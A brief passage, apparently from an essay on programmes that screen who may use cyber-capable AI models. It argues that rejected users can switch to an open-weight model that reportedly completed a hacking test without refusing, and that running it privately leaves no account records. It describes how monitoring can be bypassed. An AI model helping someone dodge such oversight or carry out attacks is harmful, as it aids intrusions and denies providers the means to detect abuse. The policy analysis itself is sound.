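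No study has followed the people these programmes reject. They can switch to the open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash, which did well in Kassianik and colleagues' hacking test without ever refusing. An honest tester who switches can still do useful work. When a thief switches and runs the model privately, the AI company also loses the account records that might have revealed the attack.
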